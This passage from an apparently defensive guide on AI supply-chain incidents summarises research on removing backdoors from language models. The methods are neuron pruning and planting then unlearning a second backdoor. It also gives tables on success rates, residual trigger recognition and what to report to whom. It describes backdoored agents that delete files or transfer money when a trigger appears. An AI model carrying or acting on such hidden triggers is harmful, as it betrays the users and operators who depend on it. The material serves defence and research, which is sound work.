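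4. **Withdraw the model if the finding holds up.** Remove compressed copies and any models fine-tuned from it, which may have inherited the backdoor. Search stored conversations for the trigger. If an agent ran a harmful command after seeing it, treat that machine as one where malicious code has run.

### Repairing weights or discarding them

Two papers from summer 2026 tested ways to remove a backdoor while keeping the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, published in July, studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Its method searches for short token sequences that have this effect. It then finds the neurons (small computing units) that react unusually to those sequences, about 0.1% of the total, and greatly reduces their weights.

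The researchers compared this with several other defences, including fine-tuning on examples of safe answers. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over four kinds of backdoor.

| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 82.36% | 54.06% | 9.39% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81.08% | 52.67% | 0.26% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 30.01% | 2.05% | 4.43% |
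| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 67.92% | 1.22% | 0.39% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 64.55% | 3.06% | 0.01% |
| Average | 65.18% | 22.61% | 2.90% |

The pruned models kept about 97% of their normal performance on average. In a separate test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, pruning reduced the success rate from 56.53% to 7.33%.

Even at the average rate of 2.90%, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts, if each attempt succeeded independently. The experiments also used the real trigger to set a threshold for the search, keeping only sequences that were more than 90% as effective. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate that threshold. The method has not been shown to work on backdoors that leak keys or write insecure code, which may not involve a request that the model would normally refuse.

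In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (August 2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues tested whether retraining can remove a backdoor. They gave Qwen3-8B agents backdoors that made them, for example, delete files or transfer money when a trigger appeared, such as a particular city or language. The defender doesn't know this trigger, so they train a second backdoor into the model with a trigger of their own, then train the model to stop acting on it, hoping that the unknown backdoor will disappear too.

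The second backdoor took hold in 100 of 115 experiments. Adding it had these effects on the original:

| Effect on the original backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still recognised the trigger but no longer carried out the original action | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

In eight of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. A defender using this method would therefore need to choose a harmless action for the second backdoor.

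The next step, removing the second backdoor, worked better. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5%. These runs included relatively few of the backdoors that had fully persisted, so the result may somewhat overstate how well the method works. Models with several backdoors were harder to clean. Adding a new backdoor erased only 28 of 78 existing ones, compared with 56 of 100 in models with just one.

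Stopping the harmful action did not always stop the model from recognising the trigger. Huang and colleagues could measure this because they had trained the agents to write a set phrase when they noticed a trigger. Three models trained to acknowledge the second trigger but refuse its action stopped carrying out the action, but still recognised the trigger 100% of the time. Another model's answers had returned to normal, but its internal calculations still contained traces of the original trigger. The study doesn't show that an attacker could use what remained. But in the earlier Llama experiments with pirate speech, backdoors that seemed to be gone came back after more training.

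Discarding flagged weights is usually better than repairing them. In both studies, the success of a repair could be measured because the real trigger was known. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell a repaired model from one whose backdoor still works. Replacing a bad copy of V4 Pro requires only a new download, and an organisation that accidentally poisoned its own fine-tuned model can remove the bad examples and train again from DeepSeek's original weights. Repair makes sense mainly when the training data no longer exists and the investigation has found the trigger. Even then, the model shouldn't control an agent, because it may have other triggers.

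### Whom to tell and what evidence to keep

| Finding | Whom to tell | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious package | The package index and the providers of all exposed keys | The package file, installation times, a copy of the disk and connection logs |
| Malicious model file | The hosting site and the publisher whose name it used | The file, its hash, the account name and the commit ID |
| Tampering router | The model's provider, the marketplace that sold access and colleagues who used it | Requests and answers, the router's address, commands that ran and any use of planted keys |
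| Flagged weights | The hosting site and the publisher, once a repeat test supports the finding | The weights, the scanner's settings, and answers with and without the trigger |

The organisation's own security team should hear about all four. Some sectors have further rules. NHS England (2026), for example, told organisations that found signs of the March LiteLLM attack to report it immediately to its cyber security operations centre. The NCSC-NZ guidance recommends preparing a response plan for AI supply-chain incidents in advance and making sure suppliers report their own incidents.

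Reports from ordinary users help. In March, PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM through its "Report project as malware" feature, and says they sped up its response. A useful report gives the exact name, version and hash, and describes what the code or model did. It shouldn't include real keys or logs that contain them.

Developers should save the malicious file before reporting it, because the host may delete the public copy. Storing it in an encrypted archive with a clear warning in the name will stop colleagues from opening it by accident. A report on flagged weights should describe the model's behaviour without accusing the publisher, who may be able to explain the trigger or may not know it exists.
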